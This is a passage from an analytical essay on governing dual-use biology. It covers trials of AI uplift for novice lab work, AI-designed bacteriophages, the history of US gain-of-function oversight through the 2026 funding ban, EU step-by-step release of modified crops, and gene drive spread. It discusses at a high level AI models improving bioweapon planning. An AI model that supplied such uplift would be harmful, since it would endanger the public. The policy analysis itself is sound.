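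Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference far too small to support any conclusion. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if novices mainly needed to watch someone do the work. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI helped them less, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

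The trial had too few successes to rule out a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best interpretation is that those models gave novices a modest benefit, quite possibly none, and probably not a transformative one.

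The trial also only partly supports the view that a lack of hands-on skill is what stops people. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on practised technique, but more than half of the internet group managed it. On another task, the models often gave wrong information about genetic sequences, a problem that newer models could fix even if users' hands-on skill didn't improve.

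The trial may have understated both the difficulty of a real project and what AI can do. Participants had a working laboratory and tackled the tasks separately, but in a real project they would have had to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials and join the steps together. Many of them also used the models poorly, and two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Developers have since released much more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

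Novices gained much more from AI on tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on biology problems that required no laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, so the users were not getting the models' best performance. Both studies used models from about the same period, which suggests that the difference in results comes mainly from the move into the laboratory. Together the studies are about as close as anyone has come to observing the overhang, but the ratio between their results is not a measure of its size, because they measured different things and the computer-based study had far fewer participants.

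### Signs that the gap is narrowing

The clearest progress is in design. In March 2025 the National Academies concluded that AI tools couldn't design a self-replicating organism such as a virus from scratch. Six months later, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used an AI model trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the work in August 2026. The model generated hundreds of designs, and Common Dreams reports that 16 of them infected and killed *E. coli* in the laboratory. Kovac explains in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that such viruses could help treat infections that resist antibiotics.

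How much this changes is disputed. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that the result was huge because some of the designed viruses outperformed the best natural ones. According to Scientific American, the new viruses are more than 90% similar to known ones and endanger only *E. coli*. The pseudonymous blogger eukaryote objects in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) that the researchers had tuned the model on close relatives of the target virus. The blogger compares this to training a model on many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* and then announcing that it can write poetry.

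The objection is fair about novelty, and it makes the result a poor guide to how AI would do with an unfamiliar virus. But a design doesn't have to be very original to be useful or dangerous, and eukaryote also wants this kind of work to stop. Larger organisms remain harder to design. War on the Rocks reports that the Arc Institute's researchers said a bacterial genome designed by a related model lacked critical elements and probably wouldn't function. As a precaution, the developers had also left viruses that infect plants and animals out of the training data. This restricts what the model can do, but it was voluntary, and another developer could include those viruses.

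Testing has changed less. Most of the designs failed, so the researchers needed a laboratory to find the few that worked. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) points out that such work still takes a huge amount of manual labour. Automated laboratories could reduce it. Some, known as cloud laboratories, use robots to run experiments for remote customers, who therefore need less skill and equipment. Transformer reported in early 2026 that many jobs still had too many complicated steps to automate fully.

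AI models are also getting better at giving the advice that usually comes from experienced colleagues. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a SecureBio test of laboratory troubleshooting designed to probe hands-on knowledge. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a leading AI model. These results deserve attention, but o3 was also among the models available in the laboratory trial, where few novices succeeded even with AI help. A good plan is evidence of design and information, but it doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

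### What the concept can predict

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that since the 1980s, people have expected one new tool after another to make biological weapons easy to produce, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. In 2009 two political scientists called synthetic biology a "well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Five years later, Jefferson and colleagues found professional researchers still struggling with every stage of the work. These earlier disappointments show how little it means to say that biology could suddenly become easy, since someone can repeat this for 40 years without being wrong. They don't prove that AI will disappoint too.

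A forecast with a date and a named bottleneck is more useful. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that within two to three years AI could give step-by-step instructions for designing lethal pathogens. Test scores since then suggest that he was right to expect rapid progress on information. But even if AI can give such instructions, people may not be able to follow them. In the 2025 trial, most novices couldn't complete much simpler work.

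The National Academies did better by listing signs to watch for. One was AI design of complete infectious agents that can replicate, which has now happened for viruses that infect bacteria. Another was designs that need hardly any laboratory testing, but the high failure rate in the same study shows that its designs still needed substantial testing. The list also includes better automated laboratories and accurate prediction of how easily a pathogen spreads and how much harm it does. Someone who used this list in 2025 would have recognized the new viruses in 2026 as a narrow advance in design that didn't remove the need for testing.

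In the invented example, the chance of success stayed low until the last bottleneck was removed. If real projects work like that, a large overhang could exist despite years of little visible change, and only measuring each bottleneck separately would distinguish it from a small one. Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with newer models, but it would have to be much bigger. They would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 12% at the usual significance level.

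Policymakers have to decide how much evidence to wait for. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants them to study what scientists can do with AI before regulating it, and meanwhile to strengthen export controls and inspections, which disrupt secret programmes at the stages where they already struggle. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants layered defences in place before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. These positions conflict less once the bottleneck is known. If skill and testing still hold most people back, automated laboratories are an obvious place to start. Their operators could begin checking customers and requests now, as many DNA suppliers do, while the robots still can't do the whole job.

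## Can reviewers identify dangerous biology before it is done?

Reviewers can recognise some kinds of dangerous experiment in advance, but the American record gives little reason to think they find most of them. Since 2004, US officials and their advisers have tried to evaluate dual-use research by vetting papers before publication, checking projects against a list of pathogens, asking experts to predict which experiments could produce a pandemic virus and, in 2026, banning federal funding for whole categories of work. Even a ban depends on prediction, because somebody has to decide whether a proposed experiment belongs in a banned category.

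### Seven kinds of experiment

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, a committee of the US National Academies under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, considered how to keep biological research from helping attackers. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report, named seven kinds of experiment that scientists should discuss before doing them or publishing the results. They are experiments that would:

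1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective
2. make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
3. make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
4. make a pathogen spread more easily
5. change which species a pathogen can infect
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
7. help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon

Because the categories describe effects rather than organisms, they can cover a germ nobody had considered a threat. The accidental mousepox virus fits the first category, although mousepox doesn't infect people. But to flag the experiment in advance, a reviewer would have had to foresee a result that surprised the scientists who made the virus.

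The Fink committee wanted scientists to do most of the judging. Under its plan, local biosafety committees, which already reviewed recombinant DNA work, would look at proposals first, and a national board would advise on hard cases. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 but gave it no power over grants. For another decade, no federal rule required universities to check proposals against the Fink report's seven categories. The report therefore stopped no projects itself, though most later US rules use some version of its list of categories.

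### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread between ferrets through the air. NIH had funded both teams. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. The natural virus hardly ever passed from person to person. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that H5N1 killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, compared with about 1.1% for COVID-19 in the United States. The true figure for H5N1 may be lower, since doctors are more likely to notice severe cases.

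A reviewer with the Fink list could have flagged both projects when they were still proposals, but the advisory board first considered them after the teams had finished the work and sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out the methods. Flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments while people debated what to do, and The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the halt lasted a year.

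In March 2012 the board read revised papers and changed its mind, unanimously about Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to six about Fouchier's. Fouchier had made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the missing details only to people with a good use for them, such as those tracking bird flu in poultry. Both journals published the work in full within months.

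The board got involved after the viruses had been made, so it could influence who read the methods but not the chance of an accident in either laboratory. Experts can disagree about how dangerous an experiment is even when they know its results. The board reversed itself in under four months on much the same evidence, and a third of its voters still dissented on Fouchier's paper. Reviewing a proposal should be harder, because reviewers also have to guess the results.

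### From lists to predictions

In March 2012 the US government told funding agencies to check their projects against a list of 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of effect, most of them similar to those in the Fink report. A project counted as "dual use research of concern" only if it involved a listed agent or toxin, had one of the seven effects and raised a serious prospect of misuse. A 2014 policy, which took effect in 2015, had researchers and their universities make the first check.

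Such a list is quick to use and leaves little room for argument about whether a project involves anthrax. But it misses dangerous work on agents that aren't listed. The 15 agents included H5N1 and the 1918 flu virus but no coronavirus, and a repeat of the mousepox experiment would have escaped review. The Federation of American Scientists calls this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see.

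The special review that followed the 2014 to 2017 funding pause relied on prediction. NIH and other agencies of the health department, HHS, had to refer any proposal that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with the potential to cause a pandemic. A departmental panel then weighed the risks and benefits and gave the agency nonbinding advice before it decided on funding. By January 2023 the panel had reviewed three proposals, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. HHS was the only department to set up such a review.

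Three proposals in about five years could mean that these experiments are rare, or that NIH was not referring them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, couldn't rule out the second explanation. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found gaps in the policy and an unclear process for reviewing and approving proposals. *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes GAO's objection that the framework allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". The advisory board reached a similar view. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has long criticised NIH, described projects as "falling through the cracks".

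A disputed experiment at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows how much depended on interpretation. Researchers with NIH money put spike proteins, which help a virus bind to its host, from eight other coronaviruses into a bat virus, and found that the modified virus could infect human cells. NIH concluded that the project didn't meet the criteria for the funding pause or the 2017 review. Critics think it should have faced both. Others reply that the original bat virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers hadn't given it a new ability. (This dispute is separate from the unresolved question of where COVID-19 came from.) People still disagree about how to classify the experiment years after its results came out, and an official reading the proposal had less information than they do.

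COVID-19 also changed ideas about which viruses deserve review. It was a global catastrophe even though it killed only a small fraction of the people it infected. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that this strengthened the case for watching a broader set of viruses. They also reported that people disagreed about whether the advisory board's proposals went too far or not far enough.

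### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024 the White House tried to combine the two methods in a policy with two categories of review. The first used a list, expanded to include every agent on the federal register of especially dangerous germs and toxins. The second covered experiments that could make a pathogen better at causing a pandemic, whatever organism the researchers started with. Universities and funding agencies would review both kinds of project before and during the work, and each funding agency's parent department would also review the second kind.

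Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long wanted tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects.

Universities had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on May 6, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), President Trump issued Executive Order 14292 on May 5, directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. NIH's *Implementation Update*, issued two days later, withdrew the agency's instructions for the policy and stopped new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH, which funds most of this work, therefore never used the merged system to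 review anything, and the replacement policy arrived almost 11 months late.

In the meantime, NIH began ending support for such research in certain foreign countries and suspending the rest. *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post* reported the suspensions in July 2025. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, put the total at more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. It also cited a letter, obtained by *Science*, in which NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed 172 more awards for possible suspension.

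Tuberculosis kills more people than any other infection, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so few experts consider it a likely source of a sudden pandemic. According to the campaigners, most of the suspended projects used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium survive drugs or hide from the immune system. Twelve had matched a clause in the order about making germs resistant to treatment. That clause closely resembles one of Fink's categories. A researcher studying how resistance arises may well have to produce resistant germs.

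NIH specialists had tried to leave some of these projects out. The *Washington Post* reported that Memoli overrode them and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the specialists considered safe. NIH replied, in a response reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that the staff had been asked only for projects that might meet the definition, but had "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones did. The pause was temporary, and a final decision would come under the new policy.

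The second, more careful review that would have made NIH's position reasonable did not come quickly. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) ("Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial") translates a *Science* report published more than a year after the order. *Science* found that 40 projects from 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some of the others studied antibodies against deadly viruses and didn't use pathogens directly. Because a laboratory has to pay its staff, a year-long pause affects it much like a cancellation.

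### The ban of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, the White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also cause serious harm to society.

Five of the outcomes would have been familiar to Fink's committee: making a germ or toxin more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, helping it resist treatment or escape detection, making it hardier or easier to spread, and changing what it can infect. The other two are making a population more susceptible to a germ or toxin and recreating an extinct germ, such as the 1918 flu virus. A footnote adds mirror life to the first category. Fink's committee wanted scientists to discuss such experiments, but the new policy bars federal money for them.

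A project that only might lead to one of these outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous research, and an agency can fund it after review. The process has several steps:

1. Before applying, the lead scientist states in writing whether the project falls into either category.
2. If it might, a committee at the scientist's institution helps to analyse the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five qualified members with no conflict of interest.
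3. The funding agency checks the scientist's statement and looks for projects that the institution missed.
4. If the agency is considering paying for a potentially dangerous project, a single independent board reviews it, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.

The board can also audit up to a quarter of the statements declaring that a project raises no concern. It must name its members and report on its recommendations every year. Agencies had until late October to set it up and until November to publish detailed guidance.

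Scientists must keep checking for danger once the work starts. If a project may have become dangerous, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that fail to recognise and report such a change face much the same penalties as under the DNA screening policy, including loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy also restricts work abroad. Agencies may not fund life-science research in "countries of concern", which include China, or research elsewhere outside the United States by people or institutions on a government list. Research that could pose a threat needs a separate assessment if it takes place in any other country with weak oversight. Work done purely on computers stays legal unless it involves a barred partner. An American scientist may therefore still design a virus with AI, but the policy applies once someone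 proposes to make it.

#### How scientists received it

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to evaluate their own work. In a statement announcing the policy, he also asked scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, including those outside the high-risk categories, because NIH considers some risk inherent in work with biological agents.

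Lipsitch, now at Stanford, had cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He was less sure about the resulting policy, telling *Science* that its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought the policy was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also pointed out that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results.

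The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) supports strong oversight but objected that the definitions are broad, the penalties high and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. The policy's text supports this objection. One definition requires a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome, and the other requires that the outcome "could potentially" follow. An institution must write a risk mitigation plan for each potentially dangerous project that goes to the board, but under the policy's definition, such a plan is not a way to allow potentially dangerous research. A footnote to the ban also calls for weighing the possible benefits for medicine, which is odd because the ban is supposed to rule the work out.

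Lipsitch's worry follows from this. A lenient official could accept almost any flu experiment because it might lead to a vaccine, and a strict one could stop most research on drug resistance. The guidance and the board's first decisions will matter more than the list of seven outcomes. Scientists who face a five-year penalty for misreading an unclear rule have good reason to choose another topic.

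### Why rare dangers produce many false alarms

Suppose that agencies receive 10,000 proposals, ten of them dangerous, and that reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous ones and mistakenly flag 5% of the others. They will find nine of the ten dangerous projects but also flag about 500 harmless ones ($0.05 \times 9{,}990$), so fewer than 2% of the flagged projects will be dangerous ($9/509 \approx 1.8\%$). Harmless projects outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

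The review still narrows the search, since about one in 57 of the flagged projects is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before the review. Banning every flagged project would stop more than 50 harmless projects for every dangerous one, but if reviewers examine each flagged project again, they can let most of the harmless ones proceed.

The table compares that first review with two alternatives. One is a narrow list that catches half of the dangerous projects but wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest. The other sends every flagged project to a second group of reviewers who are as accurate as the first and make their mistakes independently.

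| Method | Dangerous projects found | Harmless projects flagged | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9 | 500 | 1 |
| Narrow list | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Two independent reviews | 8 | 25 | 2 |

The narrow list spares 450 harmless projects but misses half of the danger. Lists suit cases where the same few agents account for most of the risk, but they handle unexpected dangers poorly. A second review removes 95% of the false alarms but misses one more dangerous project. It works this well only if the second group judges independently. If both groups use the same vague definition and worry about the same penalty, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second review will mostly add delay.

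In these terms, NIH's leaders in 2025 demanded a broad first review, while its specialists tried to go straight to the second review. Both steps are useful, but the problem was that projects stayed suspended between them. Nobody has published how many of the suspended projects were dangerous, but we would expect an unusual number of tuberculosis studies among them if reviewers matched projects to the wording of a definition without asking how likely a pandemic was.

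The 2017 system had the opposite weakness. If NIH had referred only three of the 10,000 projects in the example, it would have missed at least seven of the ten dangerous ones, however well the panel judged the three. Supporters of existing rules have argued that the small number of reported projects shows that oversight is adequate, but this follows only if somebody has checked the unreported projects.

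The new board's audits could provide that check, at least for dangers an expert can recognise from a proposal. In the example, the one missed project is among almost 9,500 that nobody flagged. A random audit of a quarter of them has a 25% chance of including it, so one year's audit would probably miss it. Repeated audits would gradually show whether scientists were overlooking a lot of dangerous work or very little. Nobody knows how many dangerous projects there really are or how accurate reviewers are, so these audits may be one of the more valuable parts of the policy.

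### Reviewing too late

American officials have often reviewed an experiment only after it caused alarm. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice they infected, and newspapers reported that a laboratory had made a deadlier virus. The university replied that the hybrid was less dangerous than the early strain, which killed all of the mice. But the hybrid was much more dangerous than omicron, which gave the mice only mild illness. A reviewer who had seen the plan in advance would first have had to decide whether to compare the hybrid with the early strain or with omicron.

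Gillum and Vogel (2022) saw the investigations that followed as part of a pattern. Every few years, officials scramble to respond without learning systematically from earlier cases. They blame this partly on the lack of a standard job description for biosafety officers and of standard procedures for institutions' internal reviews. The Federation of American Scientists calls the pattern a "whoops then fix" cycle and argues that each round scatters responsibility among more agencies. The 2025 suspensions also came late, after NIH had reviewed and funded the projects, so stopping them meant abandoning work in progress.

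The 2026 policy rightly moves the first check to before the application. This helps most when the experiment is designed to test for the danger, as when two laboratories set out to learn whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. It helps much less with surprises such as mousepox, for which the duty to stop and report is more useful. But that duty relies on scientists reporting themselves, and the heavy penalties might make some of them slower to do so, especially when they aren't sure whether a result counts as dangerous.

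### Judges with a stake in the answer

Under the earlier policies, NIH decided which of its own projects to refer for extra review, and researchers were the first to judge their own work. Neither had much reason to look hard for dangers. Berg had noticed the same problem among recombinant DNA researchers.

The independent board is an improvement on this, but Bhattacharya's description of it is generous. Scientists still make the first judgement, the funding agencies set up the board, and the board only makes recommendations for the agency to consider. Openness may do as much good as independence. The HHS panel never published its assessments, and GAO had to ask the department to explain who took part in the reviews and what expertise they had. Three years later, GAO found that HHS still did not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public, even though some HHS officials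 supported doing so.

Excluding everyone with a stake in the research would also exclude much of the expertise. The people who know most about how tuberculosis becomes drug-resistant mostly depend on studying it for their careers. A board of outsiders may be less biased but also less able to tell a routine experiment from an alarming one. The dispute over Memoli's list shows that someone without a stake in the research can bring other pressures to the decision, in that case an order from the White House. A sensible compromise is to have specialists describe the risks and people without a stake decide whether to accept them. The board's planned mix of microbiologists, ethicists and security officials could work this way.

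### Research outside the rules

*Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that Boston University officials said their hybrid virus project fell outside the rules because it was not federally funded. This loophole was sizeable. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Some admirers of the 2024 policy wanted Congress to apply it to all pandemic-risk research "regardless of funding source", according to the Harvard school's summary of their article.

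The 2026 policy closes part of the gap by requiring any institution that takes federal life-science money to look for dangerous projects paid for by others and report them every year. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring this could hurt its chances of getting federal money later. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. As with DNA synthesis screening, the government has used its grants to influence laboratories that it can't yet regulate directly.

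The Congressional Research Service warns that stricter grant conditions could also push scientists to companies beyond federal oversight or to countries with fewer restrictions. How many would move is uncertain. Few private funders took over when the government stopped paying for gain-of-function work in 2014, but a much broader definition affects many more scientists, some of whom do research with commercial value.

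### Benefits that nobody can measure

Most of these policies asked reviewers to weigh benefits against risks, and nobody has found a reliable way to do this. Estimates of the risks alone differ enormously. In 2014 Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby calculated that a laboratory working for a year on dangerous, transmissible flu had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied in 2015 with an estimate of about once in 33 billion years, which is less than a three-millionth of the low end of their range. Better records of accidents would narrow the range of estimates, but laboratories report to different bodies under different rules, and many incidents are never reported outside the institution.

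The benefits are even harder to judge, because they depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that viruses will keep evolving whatever scientists do, and that knowing which mutations are dangerous helps people choose which vaccines to stockpile. They add that only an experiment with the real virus can prove that it could become able to spread among people. Opponents doubt that such knowledge has led to treatments and would rather fund vaccines that work against whole families of viruses.

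Defenders of current practice make other good points. In July 2025, ASM and other organisations wrote that the suspended research was already subject to heavy review. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said the United States should invest in safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research that could prevent or treat illness. Safer facilities and better training would reduce the danger from accidents in all pathogen work, including the kinds that no reviewer thinks to flag, but would do little about someone who misuses a published method.

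Some researchers also argue that weighing risks against benefits can be useful even when data is missing, since people in other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete information. A rough assessment can indeed be better than none. It is most useful for comparing two ways of answering the same question, because the unknown value of the answer is then roughly the same for both. A reviewer may not know how valuable it is to learn how a flu virus adapts to mammals, but can still ask whether scientists would learn nearly as much from a weakened strain. Some ethicists would allow the dangerous experiment only if no safer method could bring the same benefit to public health.

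## Has step-by-step release worked for modified organisms and edited embryos?

Modified crops have had a good safety record under step-by-step release, but most European governments still don't let farmers grow them. Releasing in steps takes less foresight than reviewing experiments in advance, because people can start small and see what happens before deciding whether to continue. This approach suits gene drives and edited embryos much less well, because even the first real use may be impossible to undo.

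This relies on three assumptions:

1. Early stages are informative about later ones.
2. People can reverse each stage if it goes badly.
3. Someone can halt the sequence.

A restaurant chain that tries a new dish in one branch can find out whether customers like it and can take it off the menu, and head office decides whether other branches get it. With living things, any one of these can fail even if the other two work.

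### Modified crops in Europe

Under the European Union's 2001 directive, a developer takes a modified crop from the laboratory or greenhouse to field trials and then to market. The developer must assess the environmental risks and get official consent before any release, and must also test the crop in ecosystems it could affect before it goes on sale. The first consent to sell lasts for a fixed period, and the developer must keep watching for unexpected effects.

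In *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle*, the legal scholars von Kries and Winter found that no stage of this scheme obliges a developer to find out what regulators will need to know at the next one. Regulators can refuse a crop if evidence is missing, but they can't order a test whose only purpose is to inform a later stage. A developer may then report that nobody noticed any harm in the field trials, which means little if nobody looked for it. Developers could also skip a test by citing earlier studies, but the applications von Kries and Winter read often cited studies that weren't sound enough or similar enough to replace it.

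Some effects also appear only at full scale. MON 810, a modified maize, makes a protein that kills the European corn borer, an insect pest. A few test plots hardly affect how these insects evolve. But when farmers plant such crops over millions of hectares, insects that tolerate the protein leave more offspring, and pests have evolved resistance to similar crops in several countries. No small trial could have measured how fast this would happen. Because resistance takes years to develop, farmers have time to respond, for instance by planting ordinary maize nearby so that resistant insects mate with susceptible ones.

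Even so, the safety record is good. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) reviewed 25 years of work by more than 500 independent research groups and concluded that genetically modified organisms are not in themselves riskier than the products of conventional breeding. The Commission had paid for the research and was keen to promote the industry, but that many groups are unlikely to have produced a wrong answer. The conclusion is about the technique, so an individual crop could still be dangerous.

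Step-by-step release is only part of the reason modified crops have caused no obvious disaster. When von Kries and Winter compared other countries in 2011, Brazil had no rule requiring it and the United States had only a guidance document. Both grew far more modified crops than Europe, without an obvious disaster, though the comparison isn't clean because American developers ran field trials anyway. China required three stages of field testing, but its standard for passing them was vague, and stages add little caution if almost any result is good enough to move to the next one.

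#### Why the steps didn't reassure people

If the steps were meant to win public acceptance, they failed in most of Europe. EU farmers may still grow only one modified crop, MON 810, which according to EUbusiness dates from 1998, before the directive existed. Spain has about 95% of the EU's modified crop area, according to Guerrero (2025) in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*. In 2015 the EU made it easier for member states to ban cultivation on their own territory. Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors modified organisms, counted 18 that had opted out of MON 810 by the end of that year. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) upheld the opt-out procedure in February, in the case of an Italian farmer who had planted the maize anyway.

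Imports have continued, but with limited support from governments. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) allowed companies to import four modified crops for food and animal feed, but not to grow them. The Commission made the decision because member states couldn't reach a qualified majority for or against. Votes in April and June 2026 on another application, for a modified maize, also produced no opinion (European Parliament, 2026).

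Member states can opt out for reasons that no field trial could address, such as farming policy or land use. The cost of the process may even have strengthened the common objection to corporate control of seeds, because the seeds people are asked to accept are mostly corporate. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that meeting the requirements often takes many years and several tens of millions of euros, which in practice keeps out everyone except large multinationals.

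The EU has loosened the rules for some plants made with newer editing tools. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announces a law that divides these plants into two categories and keeps those with more complex changes under the existing rules. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, plants with a few changes that could have come from conventional breeding will count as conventional once officials have checked them, unless they tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides. The law will apply two years after it enters into force.

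This is a sensible change, but it came 25 years after the directive. NIH began to loosen its recombinant DNA rules after two and a half years. It could revise its own rules as evidence came in, whereas the EU needed new legislation. Few people in Europe have been able to approve the next step for a crop, though many have been able to refuse it.

### Why a small gene drive release may not stay small

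An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive built with CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome at the same place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across. The animal now has two copies, so nearly all of its offspring inherit the drive.

Let $q$ be the drive's share of all the copies of that gene in a population. If animals mate at random, a fraction $q^2$ of the next generation inherits the drive from both parents and $2q(1-q)$ inherits it from one. With perfect conversion, both groups pass on nothing but the drive. If carrying it also costs the animals nothing, its share in the next generation is

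$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q) = 2q - q^2$$

An ordinary gene that starts at 1% would stay at about 1%. The drive goes from 1% to roughly 2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 28%, 47%, 72% and then 92% in the eighth generation, because the share of copies without the drive is squared each generation ($0.99^{256} \approx 0.08$). A more cautious release helps very little, since starting at 0.1% instead of 1% delays the drive from passing 90% by only four generations.

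Real drives won't do this well, because conversion sometimes fails, carriers may be less healthy, resistance can evolve, and mosquitoes don't mate at random across a continent. But the basic problem also appears in experiments. Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* reports that one drive, which interferes with reproduction, wiped out caged mosquitoes in eight to 12 generations. In 2021 the technology also worked in large cages in Italy.

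#### The official pathway

The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) recommends four phases, much like those for other new health products. Researchers begin in the laboratory or another indoor facility. They next test the mosquitoes in large outdoor cages or at isolated sites, then in a series of open releases where they can measure whether fewer people get infected. If the results are good enough, a country may adopt the mosquitoes as a public health measure and keep monitoring them. Before each new phase, researchers need to meet criteria for safety and effectiveness, obtain regulatory and ethical approval, and have the acceptance of the people affected.

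For drives designed to persist and spread widely, the guidance acknowledges that separate phases may not be possible after the laboratory. Researchers might instead make a series of expanding releases. For this reason, James, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, had already moved the main safety decision to the end of laboratory testing, as is done for insects released to control pests or weeds. They wanted the first release to be somewhere isolated and recommended a published risk assessment by independent experts.

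This acknowledges the difficulty, but it gives up much of what made step-by-step release attractive. A regulator can stop after a crop's field trial and the crop mostly stays where it is, whereas researchers who release a drive of this kind may be unable to control how far it spreads. The people deciding whether it should leave the laboratory have to rely on models and cage experiments, which puts them in nearly the same position as the reviewers of bird flu research.

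Waiting also does harm. Think Global Health cites an estimate that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, with 95% of the burden in Africa. If a drive prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 61,000 more deaths. The World Health Organization therefore wants people to compare the risks of modified mosquitoes with the risks of doing nothing and of existing methods such as insecticides. A drive doesn't have to be perfectly safe to be worth releasing, but a mistake with one could last much longer than a mistake with a bed net.

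#### Designs that limit themselves

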